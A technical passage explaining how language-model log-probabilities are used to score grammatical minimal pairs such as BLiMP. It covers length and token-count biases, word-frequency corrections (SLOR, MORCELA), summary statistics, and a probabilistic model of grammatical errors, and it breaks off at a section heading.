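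A left-to-right model's token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole string, but a masked model's do not, because each token is used to predict the same tokens that are used to predict it. The pseudo-log-likelihood is therefore not the log-probability of the sentence. A researcher can compare two sentences under one masked model, but shouldn't compare a masked model's surprisal gap in bits with a left-to-right model's.

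Split words also distort this score. The score for "vaporized" is too high because "vapor" and "ized" are each easy to guess when the other is visible. In 2023, Carina Kauf and Anna Ivanova proposed a correction, which Ueda and colleagues adopted, that hides the later pieces of a word along with the piece being scored.

*Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) found that BLiMP scores for masked models also depend on temperature, a number that divides a model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the model less confident everywhere. Changing it can raise accuracy on some BLiMP tests by more than 10%, although the model has learned nothing new. Temperature never changes which of two words is more probable in a given position, but it changes the sizes of the log-probabilities, so it can change which of two sums over several positions is larger.

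The paper proposes reporting the highest average accuracy across all temperatures. This removes the dependence on confidence, but using the correct answers to choose the temperature makes the scores slightly too high.

### Which models can researchers score?

Researchers usually prefer base models because these are trained to give a high probability to the next token of real text, so their surprisal for a sentence estimates how unlikely the sentence is in such text. Training a model to follow instructions or to please human raters shifts its probabilities towards good replies. A chat model also normally receives text in a conversation format, so an isolated sentence about an author and some guards is an odd input for it. Its surprisal could be high because the sentence is ungrammatical or because an assistant would seldom write it.

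Researchers still test instruction-tuned models, but the best way to do so is debated, according to *MultiBLiMP 1.0*. White and Arase (2026) scored both base and instruction-tuned models on *FreqBLiMP*, a version of BLiMP that controls word frequency, but gave their main accuracy results for the base models. The main alternative to comparing probabilities is to ask the model which sentence is acceptable, but its answer may not match its probabilities.

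For models that run only on a company's servers, the method also depends on what the company's interface returns. Scoring a sentence requires the log-probabilities of text that the researcher supplies. Some interfaces return only the text that a model writes, so the method can't be used with them. If an interface returns log-probabilities only for the model's own output, a researcher can enter "The author near the guards" and compare "is" and "are" as the next token, provided the interface lists both. This doesn't give the surprisal of a whole sentence.

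These limits affect which models appear in published comparisons. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 30 models, including several without public weights. By default, HELM computed the probability of each BLiMP sentence separately. The ten models that White and Arase tested in 2026 all have public weights. Results like theirs therefore provide little evidence about a commercial model whose provider does not return probabilities for input text, even if the company also publishes smaller open models.

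### Totals and averages

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so each token lowers the sentence's total or leaves it unchanged. This makes totals hard to compare between sentences with different numbers of tokens. The numbers below are made up.

| Sentence | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −30 | −5 |
| B | 8 | −32 | −4 |

Sentence A has the higher total and sentence B has the higher average, so the two scores rank them differently. The total measures how probable the whole string is, while the average measures how predictable its tokens are. Suppose B is A with two easily guessed tokens added at the end, each with a log-probability of −1. The average rises from −5 to −4, even though B still contains any grammatical error in A. Totals instead favor short sentences, so a short ungrammatical sentence can score higher than a long grammatical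 one, as with the submarine and the apples.

The standard BLiMP score is a sentence's total log-probability. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows this convention, even though it corrects for length or baseline probability on eight question-answering tests. *A Variational Framework for Improving Naturalness in Generative Spoken Language Models* (2025) instead divides by sequence length when scoring some of its models on a spoken version of BLiMP, and Ueda and colleagues list several earlier studies that used corrected scores. Published accuracies on BLiMP-style tests may therefore not be comparable.

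Per-token averages also depend on the tokenizer. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out, two models can give every string the same probability and still have different per-token averages. If a sentence has a total log-probability of −12, a tokenizer that splits it into four tokens gives an average of −3, and one that splits it into six gives −2. Some evaluations instead divide the total by the number of characters, as *OLMES* (2024) describes, or by the number of bytes, an option in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), because neither count depends on the tokenizer. But if two sentences are equally probable, dividing by characters or bytes still gives the longer one the better score.

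*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) uses total log-probability to compare models with different tokenizers. It argues that splitting a sentence differently changes how its log-probability is divided among the tokens, but not the total. The paper also checked whether each model's preferred sentences had fewer tokens. Some models showed significant differences, but there was no systematic association between token count and preference.

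That argument holds for the arithmetic, but how a word is split into tokens can also affect what a model learns about it. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment by Pietro Lesci and colleagues, who found that a string can be up to 17 times as probable when it is one token in the vocabulary as when it is two. A factor of 17 is about 4.1 bits, more than twice the 1.7-bit gap that GPT-2 showed for the rusty keys.

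### Pairs with unequal token counts

BLiMP's designers matched the two sentences of a pair by the number of vocabulary entries, but a tokenizer can still split those entries into different numbers of tokens. To measure how often this happens, Ueda and colleagues regenerated BLiMP with a corrected vocabulary and kept the 31 sets (31,000 pairs) in which at least one pair had unequal token counts. With GPT-2's tokenizer, 8,632 of these pairs (28%) had unequal counts, which is about 13% of all 67,000 pairs in the benchmark. For the other three models they tested, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, the share of the 31,000 pairs was between 23% and 28%.

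Their example compares "That ice vaporized." with the ungrammatical "That ice resembles.", which lacks an object.

| Sentence | That | ice | Verb | Full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That ice vaporized. | −6.0 | −10.1 | −9.8 and −5.3 | −4.9 | −36.0 |
| That ice resembles. | −6.0 | −10.1 | −10.6 | −7.9 | −34.5 |

(The totals differ slightly from the column sums because of rounding.) The missing object does affect the model's prediction, since the log-probability of the full stop is three units lower after "resembles" than after "vaporized". But the log-probability of "vaporized" is 4.5 units lower than that of "resembles", so the ungrammatical sentence gets the higher total. The per-token averages, about −7.2 for the grammatical sentence and −8.6 for the ungrammatical one, would rank the pair correctly.

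Ueda and colleagues checked how common this effect is by comparing accuracy on three groups of pairs: those in which both sentences have the same number of tokens, those in which the acceptable sentence has more, and those in which it has fewer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa base on four of the sets.

| BLiMP set | Model | Equal | Acceptable sentence longer | Acceptable sentence shorter |
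|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate noun after "by" in a passive | GPT-2 | 73.6 | 32.7 | 95.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 75.9 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Verbs that can drop their object | GPT-2 | 59.0 | 15.2 | 82.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 65.3 | 63.1 | 70.3 |
| Verbs of change without an object | GPT-2 | 71.2 | 47.6 | 96.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 77.1 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| Agreement across a distracting noun | GPT-2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 90.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 97.0 | 98.4 | 96.9 |

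GPT-2's accuracy on verbs that can drop their object ranged from 15% to 82% depending on which sentence had more tokens. BERT showed similar effects. RoBERTa was much less sensitive, and Ueda and colleagues could not explain why. The effect was worst when the acceptable sentence was more than two tokens longer.

Ueda and colleagues conclude that models favour the sentence with fewer tokens whether or not it is acceptable. Their comparison does not fully isolate token count, because words that split into several tokens tend to be rare, and a rare word would have a high surprisal even as a single token. The verb in "That ice vaporized." may have a high surprisal for both reasons. Whatever the cause, some of a BLiMP score reflects vocabulary.

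Averaging did not remove the bias. Longer sentences tended to have better averages, and accuracy still varied with the difference in token count. Ueda and colleagues also tried a milder correction, PenLP, which divides the total log-probability of a sentence of n tokens by ((n + 5)/6)^0.8. In the made-up example above, it gives A about −18.5 and B about −17.2, so B still scores higher, but by a smaller proportion than with the average. PenLP made accuracy fairly stable on BLiMP and on a test of social stereotypes, but not on a third dataset, which tests knowledge about everyday concepts. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted the strength of the length correction to human ratings and also found that dividing by length overcorrects.

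As a remedy, Ueda and colleagues recommend building sentence pairs with equal token counts. Their program generates a pair and counts the tokens in each sentence with the tokenizer of every model under test. If the counts differ for any model, it replaces the words that distinguish the ungrammatical sentence and tries again, giving up after ten attempts. They call the result FairBLiMP.

On the set of verbs of change, RoBERTa scored 76.2% and BERT 59.8% on the regenerated version of BLiMP, but on FairBLiMP the scores were much closer, at 76.4% and 73.3%. On the set that tests whether the subject of a verb can perform the action, GPT-2 fell from first of the four models on the regenerated BLiMP (82.9%) to last on FairBLiMP (67.1%).

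Some of these changes may come from the new words rather than the equal token counts, since the program changes both. Adding a model with a different tokenizer to FairBLiMP also means generating the pairs again, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. A simpler option is to keep the original benchmark and report results separately for the pairs that have equal token counts under every model. This subset is smaller and may contain fewer rare words.

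### Summarizing many pairs

The usual summary is accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy well below 50% means that the ungrammatical sentence systematically scores better, often because the two sentences differ in some other way, such as token count. Accuracy is easy to compare across models and does not depend on the unit of surprisal, but a gap of 0.01 bits counts the same as a gap of 10 bits.

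The mean surprisal gap, which White and Arase report alongside accuracy, reflects the size of each difference, but a few extreme pairs can dominate it. If four pairs have gaps of 1, 1, 1 and −9 bits, accuracy is 75% but the mean gap is −1.5 bits. Reports of the mean should therefore include accuracy, or at least show how the gaps are distributed.

Continuous measures are most useful for small or partly trained models. Qian and colleagues explain that the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily during training, but accuracy does not improve until that answer becomes more probable than the alternatives. In their study of multiple-choice questions and text generation, the probability of the correct answer tracked progress better than accuracy did for small models, while accuracy became more competitive for larger ones. Similarly, on minimal pairs, a model whose average gap moves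 from −6 bits to −1 bit has learned something, even if its accuracy has barely changed.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", answers a different question. It is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence has a higher log-probability than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where the two need not belong to the same pair. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Consider two made-up pairs:

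| Pair | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −24 |
| 2 | −50 | −53 |

The model gets both pairs right, so its accuracy is 100%. AUC compares each grammatical sentence with each ungrammatical one, which gives four comparisons. The grammatical sentence scores higher in three of them, but the grammatical sentence in pair 2 (−50) scores lower than the ungrammatical sentence in pair 1 (−24), so the AUC is 0.75. If the pairs cover many topics and lengths, the AUC can fall close to 0.5 even when accuracy stays high.

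AUC is therefore the right measure for testing whether surprisal separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. Accuracy is the right measure for testing whether a model is sensitive to a contrast when everything else is held constant, and high accuracy is still evidence of that sensitivity when AUC is low.

Any of these summaries needs a measure of uncertainty, and the large number of pairs can make the results look more precise than they are. If all 67,000 BLiMP pairs were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.3 percentage points. But the 1,000 pairs in a set come from the same template and test the same contrast, so a single bias in the model can affect many of them. For example, a bias against "ever" can determine the results for a whole set of polarity pairs, in which case the pairs after the first hundred add little information.

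The vocabulary of the original BLiMP adds to the problem. White and Arase counted 2,607 lemmas (dictionary forms) among its nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the 20 most common made up 14.3% of the occurrences of those words. In their own versions, the 20 most common made up less than 5%.

A more cautious approach is to calculate one accuracy for each set and treat the 67 results as the observations. If they had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the interval around the average would be about 5 points either way, some 16 times as wide as the interval that assumes independent pairs. White and Arase do something similar in their plots, basing their confidence bands on the set averages. When two models are tested on the same sets, a researcher can also calculate the difference in their accuracy on each set. This removes the variation from some sets being harder for both models, so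 it can reveal a consistent difference that two separate intervals would hide.

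## Word frequency and the scores that correct for it

Rare words, like extra length, raise a sentence's surprisal whether or not the sentence is grammatical. *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) compares "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". Speakers find the two about equally acceptable, but "yak" is much rarer than "cat", so the second sentence has a higher surprisal.

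If "yak" occurs a hundred times less often than "cat", and the context does not help to predict either word, a model that has learned these frequencies gives "yak" about 6.6 bits more surprisal, almost four times the 1.7-bit gap between the two sentences about rusty keys. Context can shrink or even reverse the difference, since "yak" may well be the more likely word in a story about herders in Tibet.

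When the two sentences in a pair share almost all their words, a rare word raises the surprisal of both, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference between them. But if the sentences have different words, the effect remains, and a researcher needs a score that corrects for word frequency.

### Pairs that share their words

The sentences "The yak near the gates is tired" and "The yak near the gates are tired" are identical up to the verb, so the rarity of "yak" has no effect on the difference in their log-probabilities. The effect of a rare word after the verb would cancel only approximately, because the words before it differ between the two sentences. The frequency of the changed word itself does not cancel, which matters more for BLiMP's "disturbing" and "boasting" than for "is" and "are".

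Rare words could also affect the gap indirectly. If "yak" is rare in a model's training data, the model may not have learned that the word is singular, in which case it cannot apply the agreement rule even if it has learned the rule. To test for such effects, White and Arase rebuilt all 67 BLiMP sets at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per set at each level. They chose new nouns, verbs and adjectives but kept the contrast that each set tests. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each further point means ten times as many.

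| Level | Zipf range | Occurrences per million words | Example (grammatical / ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.5–5.5 | about 3 to 300 | Andrea isn't avoided / responded by Irene. |
| Low | 2.4–3.2 | about 0.25 to 1.6 | All fitters are lauded / toiled by most laymen. |
| Very low | 1.2–2.2 | about 0.016 to 0.16 | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman. |

All seven base models gave steadily lower probabilities to sentences as the words became rarer. Between the most and the least frequent words, the log-probability of the grammatical sentences fell by an average of 2.58 per word, or about 20 over an eight-word sentence. The average gap between the two sentences of a pair hardly changed. In the same units, it was 2.70 at the high frequency level and 2.62 at the very low level.

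Accuracy fell only slightly. (In this table and the next, the changes can differ by 0.1 from the other columns because of rounding.)

| Base model | High | Low | Very low | Change, high to very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
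| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

The larger model lost less accuracy than the smaller one in the Llama family, but more in the Gemma and Qwen families.

These averages combine sets with very different results. The next table gives the seven models' average accuracy on some of the sets that changed most.

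| BLiMP set | High | Very low | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passives, first set | 80.4% | 65.8% | −14.7 |
| Which of two nouns "himself" or "herself" refers to | 66.4% | 55.6% | −10.7 |
| Passives, second set | 81.6% | 71.4% | −10.2 |
| Gender of "himself", "herself" and "itself" | 97.4% | 90.1% | −7.3 |
| Agreement with irregular plural subjects, second set | 80.1% | 87.2% | +7.1 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 66.3% | 74.7% | +8.4 |

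The losses are largest where the correct choice depends on a fact about a particular word. People lug things but do not loll them, so only "lugged" can be passive, and the forms of the verbs don't show this. A model can match "himself" to "widower" only if it has learned that a widower is a man. Agreement is different because the verb's ending is visible and the same ending works for thousands of verbs, including rare ones.

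On one set, which tests adjectives such as "tedious", accuracy fell even more, by 24.4 points. But English has too few adjectives of the right kind to fill the rare levels, so the set includes more common ones. On a companion set with the same shortage, accuracy rose by 12.2 points. White and Arase treat results on such sets as descriptive only.

Common words can make a test easier, but they can also make it harder by forming misleading combinations. Removing these combinations probably explains the gains in agreement. In the sentence "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the ungrammatical version has "have", and "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence. In the very rare version, the noun before the verb is "zombis", and "zombis have" seldom appears in training text. The median loss in accuracy from a distracting noun of this kind shrank from 24.3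 points at the high frequency level to 17.1 at the very low level.

People have trouble with the rarest words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 of the sets. On the eight sets where the models' accuracy declined, the speakers could not decide on 15.6% of high-frequency pairs and 32.5% of very rare ones. When they could not decide on a very rare pair, they usually said that they did not know some of the words. When they did decide, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time on high-frequency pairs and 87.7% on very rare ones. On three sets where the models were stable, the speakers stayed at about 98%. A speaker can know English grammar without knowing whether "loll" takes an object, and the same could be true of a model.

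Some of the decline also comes from flawed pairs. When White and Arase kept only the pairs for which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the decline on the eight sets shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. (For this check they scored the models by asking them about each sentence instead of comparing log-probabilities.)

White and Arase also tested two other explanations, one of which was token count. Rare words split into more tokens, so the grammatical sentences averaged 9.7 tokens at the high-frequency level and 14.0 at the very-low-frequency level, with almost the same number of words. When they matched the pairs on token count, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, although they could match only about a third of the pairs.

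The other explanation is that models rely on remembered combinations of words, such as a verb with its usual object. White and Arase looked up such combinations in a large corpus of American English. They found that 17.7% of the combinations at the high level never occurred in the corpus, compared with 86.3% at the very low level. If the models had chosen the grammatical sentence mainly by recognizing familiar combinations, accuracy should have fallen by far more than 1.5 points.

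Small differences on this benchmark need caution, because regenerating its sentences also changed the scores. Six of the seven models scored lower on the high-frequency version than on the original BLiMP, and the median drop was 1.6 points, although both versions use common words. Going from common words to very rare ones had an effect of about the same size.

### Sentences with different words: SLOR

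Some comparisons involve sentences with few words in common. For example, linguists have collected ratings for thousands of single sentences, and checking a model's scores against those ratings requires comparing sentences on unrelated topics, such as authors and submarines.

A probability cutoff cannot separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lau and colleagues point out that the probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or higher. Any cutoff above zero therefore admits only finitely many sentences, but a language has infinitely many grammatical ones.

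The most widely used correction comes from Pauls and Klein (2012), in *Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets*. They had built a language model that predicts words from fragments of a sentence's grammatical structure, and they wanted to use its probabilities to tell good English from bad. They proposed the syntactic log-odds ratio, which they abbreviated as SLR and later authors call SLOR:

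SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability under the language model, and ℓ is the sentence's length in tokens. The sentence's log-probability under a unigram model is u. A unigram model ignores context and assigns each token a probability equal to its share of all tokens in a large corpus, so u is the sum of the logarithms of those shares for the tokens in the sentence.

Both p and u are sums over the same tokens, so their difference is also a sum over tokens:

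SLOR = (1/ℓ) × Σ log [ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) / P(wₜ) ]

The fraction in brackets is a token's probability in context divided by its overall frequency. SLOR is the average logarithm of this fraction. A high score means the words fit well with what comes before them, whether they are common or rare.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "cat" has an overall frequency of 1 in 2¹⁴ tokens and "yak" 1 in 2²¹. After "I saw a", a model gives "cat" a probability of 1/2⁹ and "yak" a probability of 1/2¹⁶. The surprisal of "yak" is 7 bits higher than that of "cat", but each word is 2⁵ times as probable in this context as it is overall, so each contributes 5 bits to the sum. The two sentences have the same SLOR, which agrees with speakers' judgments that they are equally acceptable.

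This works out exactly because the example assumes that context raises the probability of both words by the same factor. Pauls and Klein described their score as a crude way of subtracting out the meaning of a sentence. The score worked much better for choosing between two versions of a sentence than for judging single sentences.

Within a minimal pair, SLOR usually makes little difference. If the two sentences contain the same tokens in a different order, they have the same u and ℓ, so SLOR ranks them as log-probability does. If they differ in one word and have the same length, their u values differ only by the difference between the two words' log-frequencies. SLOR matters most when the sentences have little in common.

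Lau and colleagues tested how well SLOR and other scores predict people's ratings. They took sentences from the British National Corpus and Wikipedia and had software translate them into another language and back, which introduces many kinds of error. Crowd workers rated how acceptable each sentence was. Lau and colleagues trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words and correlated each score with the average rating. The table gives the results for their recurrent neural network, an older type of network related to the LSTM, on the two English collections of 2,500 sentences each.

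| Score | Formula | British National Corpus | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | p | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Corrected for length only | p / ℓ | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Corrected for frequency by subtraction | p − u | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Corrected for frequency by division | −p / u | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| SLOR | (p − u) / ℓ | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| One randomly chosen person's rating | | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Subtracting u without dividing by length did not help. Most tokens are more probable in context than by frequency alone, so each adds a positive amount to p − u, and long sentences get high scores. Dividing p by u does almost as well as SLOR because both grow with length, so the ratio also corrects for length.

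SLOR was the best whole-sentence score overall, but it did not always help. On 133 example sentences from David Adger's textbook, the correlation between the same network's scores and the ratings was 0.32 with plain log-probability but 0.23 with SLOR. These sentences are mostly under ten words long, and often a single word causes the problem. Averaging over the whole sentence can dilute that word's effect. Lau and colleagues found that scores based on a sentence's few least expected words often did as well as SLOR or better.

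### How much to correct: MORCELA

SLOR subtracts all of u, as if a word that is ten times rarer always had a probability ten times lower in context. Tjuatja and colleagues doubted that this holds for modern models and proposed a score in which the size of the correction can vary. They call it MORCELA, for Magnitude-Optimized Regression for Controlling Effects on Linguistic Acceptability:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

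The number β sets how much of the frequency correction to apply, and γ adjusts the correction for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is the same as SLOR. The relationship is easier to see when the formula is rearranged:

MORCELA = SLOR + (1 − β) × u/ℓ + γ/ℓ

The choice of β can change which of two sentences scores higher, for example when both are ten tokens long but one has rarer words.

| Sentence | p | u | SLOR | MORCELA with β = 0.6 and γ = 0 |
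|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −40 | −70 | (−40 + 70) / 10 = 3.0 | (−40 + 42) / 10 = 0.2 |
| Second | −48 | −80 | (−48 + 80) / 10 = 3.2 | (−48 + 48) / 10 = 0.0 |

The first sentence has the higher log-probability, −40 against −48. The second sentence's rarer words lower its u by 10, and SLOR corrects for the full 10. This more than makes up for the 8 by which the second sentence trails in p, so it has the higher SLOR. With β = 0.6, the correction is only 6, and the first sentence scores higher. The two sentences tie at β = 0.8. Because they have the same length, γ adds the same amount to both and cannot change the order.

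Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ by fitting a linear regression that predicts people's ratings from p/ℓ, u/ℓ and 1/ℓ. If the weights on these three quantities are a, b and c, then β = −b/a and γ = c/a.

The ratings covered 1,450 example sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, in matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that were equally plausible. Native speakers in the United States rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the scores were standardized for each person. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the sentences, measured the correlation on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every sentence. The models came from the Pythia and OPT families and ranged from 14 million to 30 billion parameters.

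Calculating u requires token frequencies from the model's training data. Pythia's training data are public, but OPT's are not, so Tjuatja and colleagues had the largest OPT model they tested generate a large amount of text and estimated the frequencies from the probabilities it gave to each token while generating it.

MORCELA predicted the ratings better than SLOR for every model. The gain was greatest for the two largest Pythia models, whose correlation with the ratings was about 0.33 with plain log-probability, 0.49 with SLOR and 0.66 with MORCELA. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated the highest correlation that any score could be expected to reach by randomly splitting each sentence's ratings into two groups, whose averages correlated at 0.86. For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA therefore closed almost half the gap between SLOR and this ceiling.

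The table gives the fitted values for some of the models.

| Model | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.892 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.756 | 11.0 | 0.613 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.645 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT 125M | 0.743 | 13.4 | 0.606 |
| OPT 30B | 0.611 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

(The paper lists a higher correlation, 0.751, for OPT 350M. This is almost certainly a misprint, since that model's prediction errors were larger than those of OPT 1.3B, which has a correlation of 0.637.)

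Every fitted β was below 1, so SLOR corrects too much for frequency. A rare word lowers a model's log-probability for the sentence, but by less than its frequency alone would suggest, because the context makes up for some of the rarity. A β of 0.645 means that the best correction subtracts about 65% of u. β tended to fall as models grew, so SLOR overcorrects most for the largest ones. In the made-up example above, the ranking changes at β = 0.8. The values fitted to the three smallest Pythia models would rank the second sentence higher, and those fitted to all the other models would rank the first sentence higher.

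Every fitted γ was positive, so dividing by length also overcorrects. Adding γ/ℓ raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. With Pythia 12B's value of 11.6, a five-token sentence gains 2.3 and a 20-token sentence gains 0.6. A likely reason is that the first few tokens of a sentence have little context, so p is hardly higher than u there. These tokens make up a larger share of the average in a short sentence and pull it down.

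Most of the improvement over SLOR came from the length term. For Pythia 12B, the squared error of the predictions was 677.6 with SLOR. Fitting only the frequency term, β, reduced it to 670.0, and fitting only the length term, γ, reduced it to 544.9. Fitting both reduced it to 498.8, so the frequency correction matters once the length correction is right. Statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters also favoured fitting both for all but the smallest model.

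Unlike SLOR, MORCELA needs human ratings, and researchers have to fit its two parameters again for each model. The fitted values may also not carry over to other kinds of sentences or other languages, since they come from 1,450 English examples written by linguists. But SLOR's errors grow with model size, so using it for every model makes large models look less similar to people than they are and understates how much they improve on small ones.

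### Frequency as a rival explanation

Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the lower β of larger models to their better predictions of rare words. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but common in articles about that compound, so a model that uses the article well will give the name a higher probability. To test this explanation, they used about 100 million tokens of text to measure how steeply each Pythia model's log-probability for a token rises with the token's overall frequency. Models with flatter slopes generally had a lower β and agreed better with people's ratings.

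In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found the opposite trend for reading times, with surprisal from larger models predicting less accurately how long people take to read a word. Later work by Oh and others traced this to rare words, which larger models predict better than human readers do. A small model's surprisal may therefore match human behaviour partly because it stays close to word frequency, which also affects how people read.

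In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) compared how well a word's rarity and its surprisal in the sentence predict human ratings of metaphor novelty. Across 15,155 words used as metaphors, rarity in general English had a rank correlation of 0.66 with novelty. Surprisal had a lower correlation for all eight Pythia models, from 0.45 for the smallest down to 0.31 for the largest.

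They also followed the smallest model, Pythia 70M, through its training. Its surprisal predicted novelty best after only 128 training steps, with a correlation of 0.62. At that point its surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with how rare a word was in the training text seen so far. With further training the model learned to use context, and its surprisal became a worse predictor of novelty.

Momen and Zarrieß did not report how much surprisal adds once frequency is known, but their published correlations are enough to estimate it. If x is the correlation between surprisal and novelty, y the correlation between surprisal and rarity, and z the correlation between rarity and novelty, the correlation between surprisal and novelty with rarity held constant is:

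(x − yz) / √((1 − y²)(1 − z²))

With z = 0.66, this gives the last column of the table. Rarity again means rarity in general English, which correlated slightly less strongly with surprisal than rarity in the training text did.

| Source of surprisal | With novelty (x) | With rarity (y) | With novelty, rarity held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M after 128 steps | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Pythia 70M, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
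| Pythia 12B, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

By this estimate, surprisal adds little to frequency at any stage, and the early model with the strongest correlation adds no more than the fully trained one. Correlations between surprisal and acceptability ratings across unrelated sentences may also reflect word frequency, for instance if the unacceptable sentences happen to contain rarer words. Reporting the correlation for frequency alone is an easy way to check.

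In other cases, surprisal adds information that frequency does not have. Portillo López (2026), in *From Exposure to Expectation*, used 46,442 eye-tracking measurements of how long a reader looked at a word, taken from 45 Chilean adults reading 12 short passages in Spanish. Surprisal came from mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right language model. A regression predicted the logarithm of viewing time from surprisal, word frequency and word length together, so each effect is estimated with the other two held constant.

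All three had reliable effects. On a standardized scale, length had the largest, at 0.27. Surprisal had an effect of 0.087, and frequency an effect of −0.066, since readers spend less time on common words. Each additional bit of surprisal made readers look at a word about 1.3% longer. The effect of surprisal was the same with a second source of word frequencies. It shrank to 0.050 when mGPT could see only the three preceding words, but it remained reliable. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, since the first had a tokenization error in this analysis.)

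In the same paper, Portillo López tested whether surprisal predicts the age at which Spanish-speaking children learn 225 nouns, and the result resembles the one for metaphors. A noun's frequency in speech to children was a strong predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.59, and frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age. Six measures of surprisal, from three language models with two kinds of context each, all correlated with age. But none explained more than 1.1 percentage points of variation beyond frequency and length, and none of these gains was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

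The contrast between reading and learning is uncertain. When Portillo López compared the two directly, using correlations that controlled for frequency and length, the difference was significant for surprisal calculated from real utterances to children, but not from a fixed sentence about a mother picking something up. The models had also learned mostly from text written by adults, so their surprisal may be a poor estimate of what a two-year-old expects to hear.

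## Plausibility: separating what a sentence says from whether it is grammatical

Even after correction for length and word frequency, a sentence's probability still depends on what the sentence is about. Since people seldom mention anyone named Cordelia, a good model could give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself". Hu and colleagues argue that such a preference would not show a failure to learn grammar. They built a simple mathematical model of how sentences are produced, which they used to work out when a difference in probability is evidence about grammar.

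### Messages and errors

In this model, a writer starts with a message and then puts it into words, either correctly or with a grammatical error. A reader sees only the resulting string. Its probability is therefore a sum over every message the writer could have had in mind, and over both ways of expressing each one:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the string, m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer followed the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability of the message, P(g | m) is the probability that the writer follows or breaks the grammar when expressing m, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is exactly s, given m and g.

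Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. In real language, different sentences can describe the same event, as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" do. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so these two sentences express different messages. If a string is ambiguous, they treat all its meanings as one message.

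They also assume that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. If the chance of an error is ε, and a writer who makes an error could make any of K different mistakes, then each particular mistake has a chance of about ε/K, and two particular mistakes together about (ε/K)².

Now take the earlier pair "The author near the guards is tired" and "The author near the guards are tired", and call the shared message m*. The grammatical sentence appears whenever someone expresses m* without an error:

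P(grammatical) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m*)

The same string could also come from a botched attempt at some other message, but Hu and colleagues assume that this adds very little. Since ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, and so:

log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m*)

The ungrammatical sentence can only come from an error. If it is one mistake away from the grammatical sentence, then:

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m*) + log(ε/K)

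Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log P(m*) and leaves a surprisal gap of log(K/ε). If one sentence in a hundred contains an error and there are ten possible mistakes, the gap is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The gap is the same for a sentence about tired authors as for one about tired volcanoes, although the message about volcanoes is much less probable.

The full derivation has one more term because an ungrammatical string may be one mistake away from several grammatical sentences, and all their messages add to its probability. If these messages together are R times as probable as m*, the gap shrinks by log R. Hu and colleagues assume that R is about the same for every minimal pair, so it shifts all the gaps about equally.

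### Where the assumptions fail

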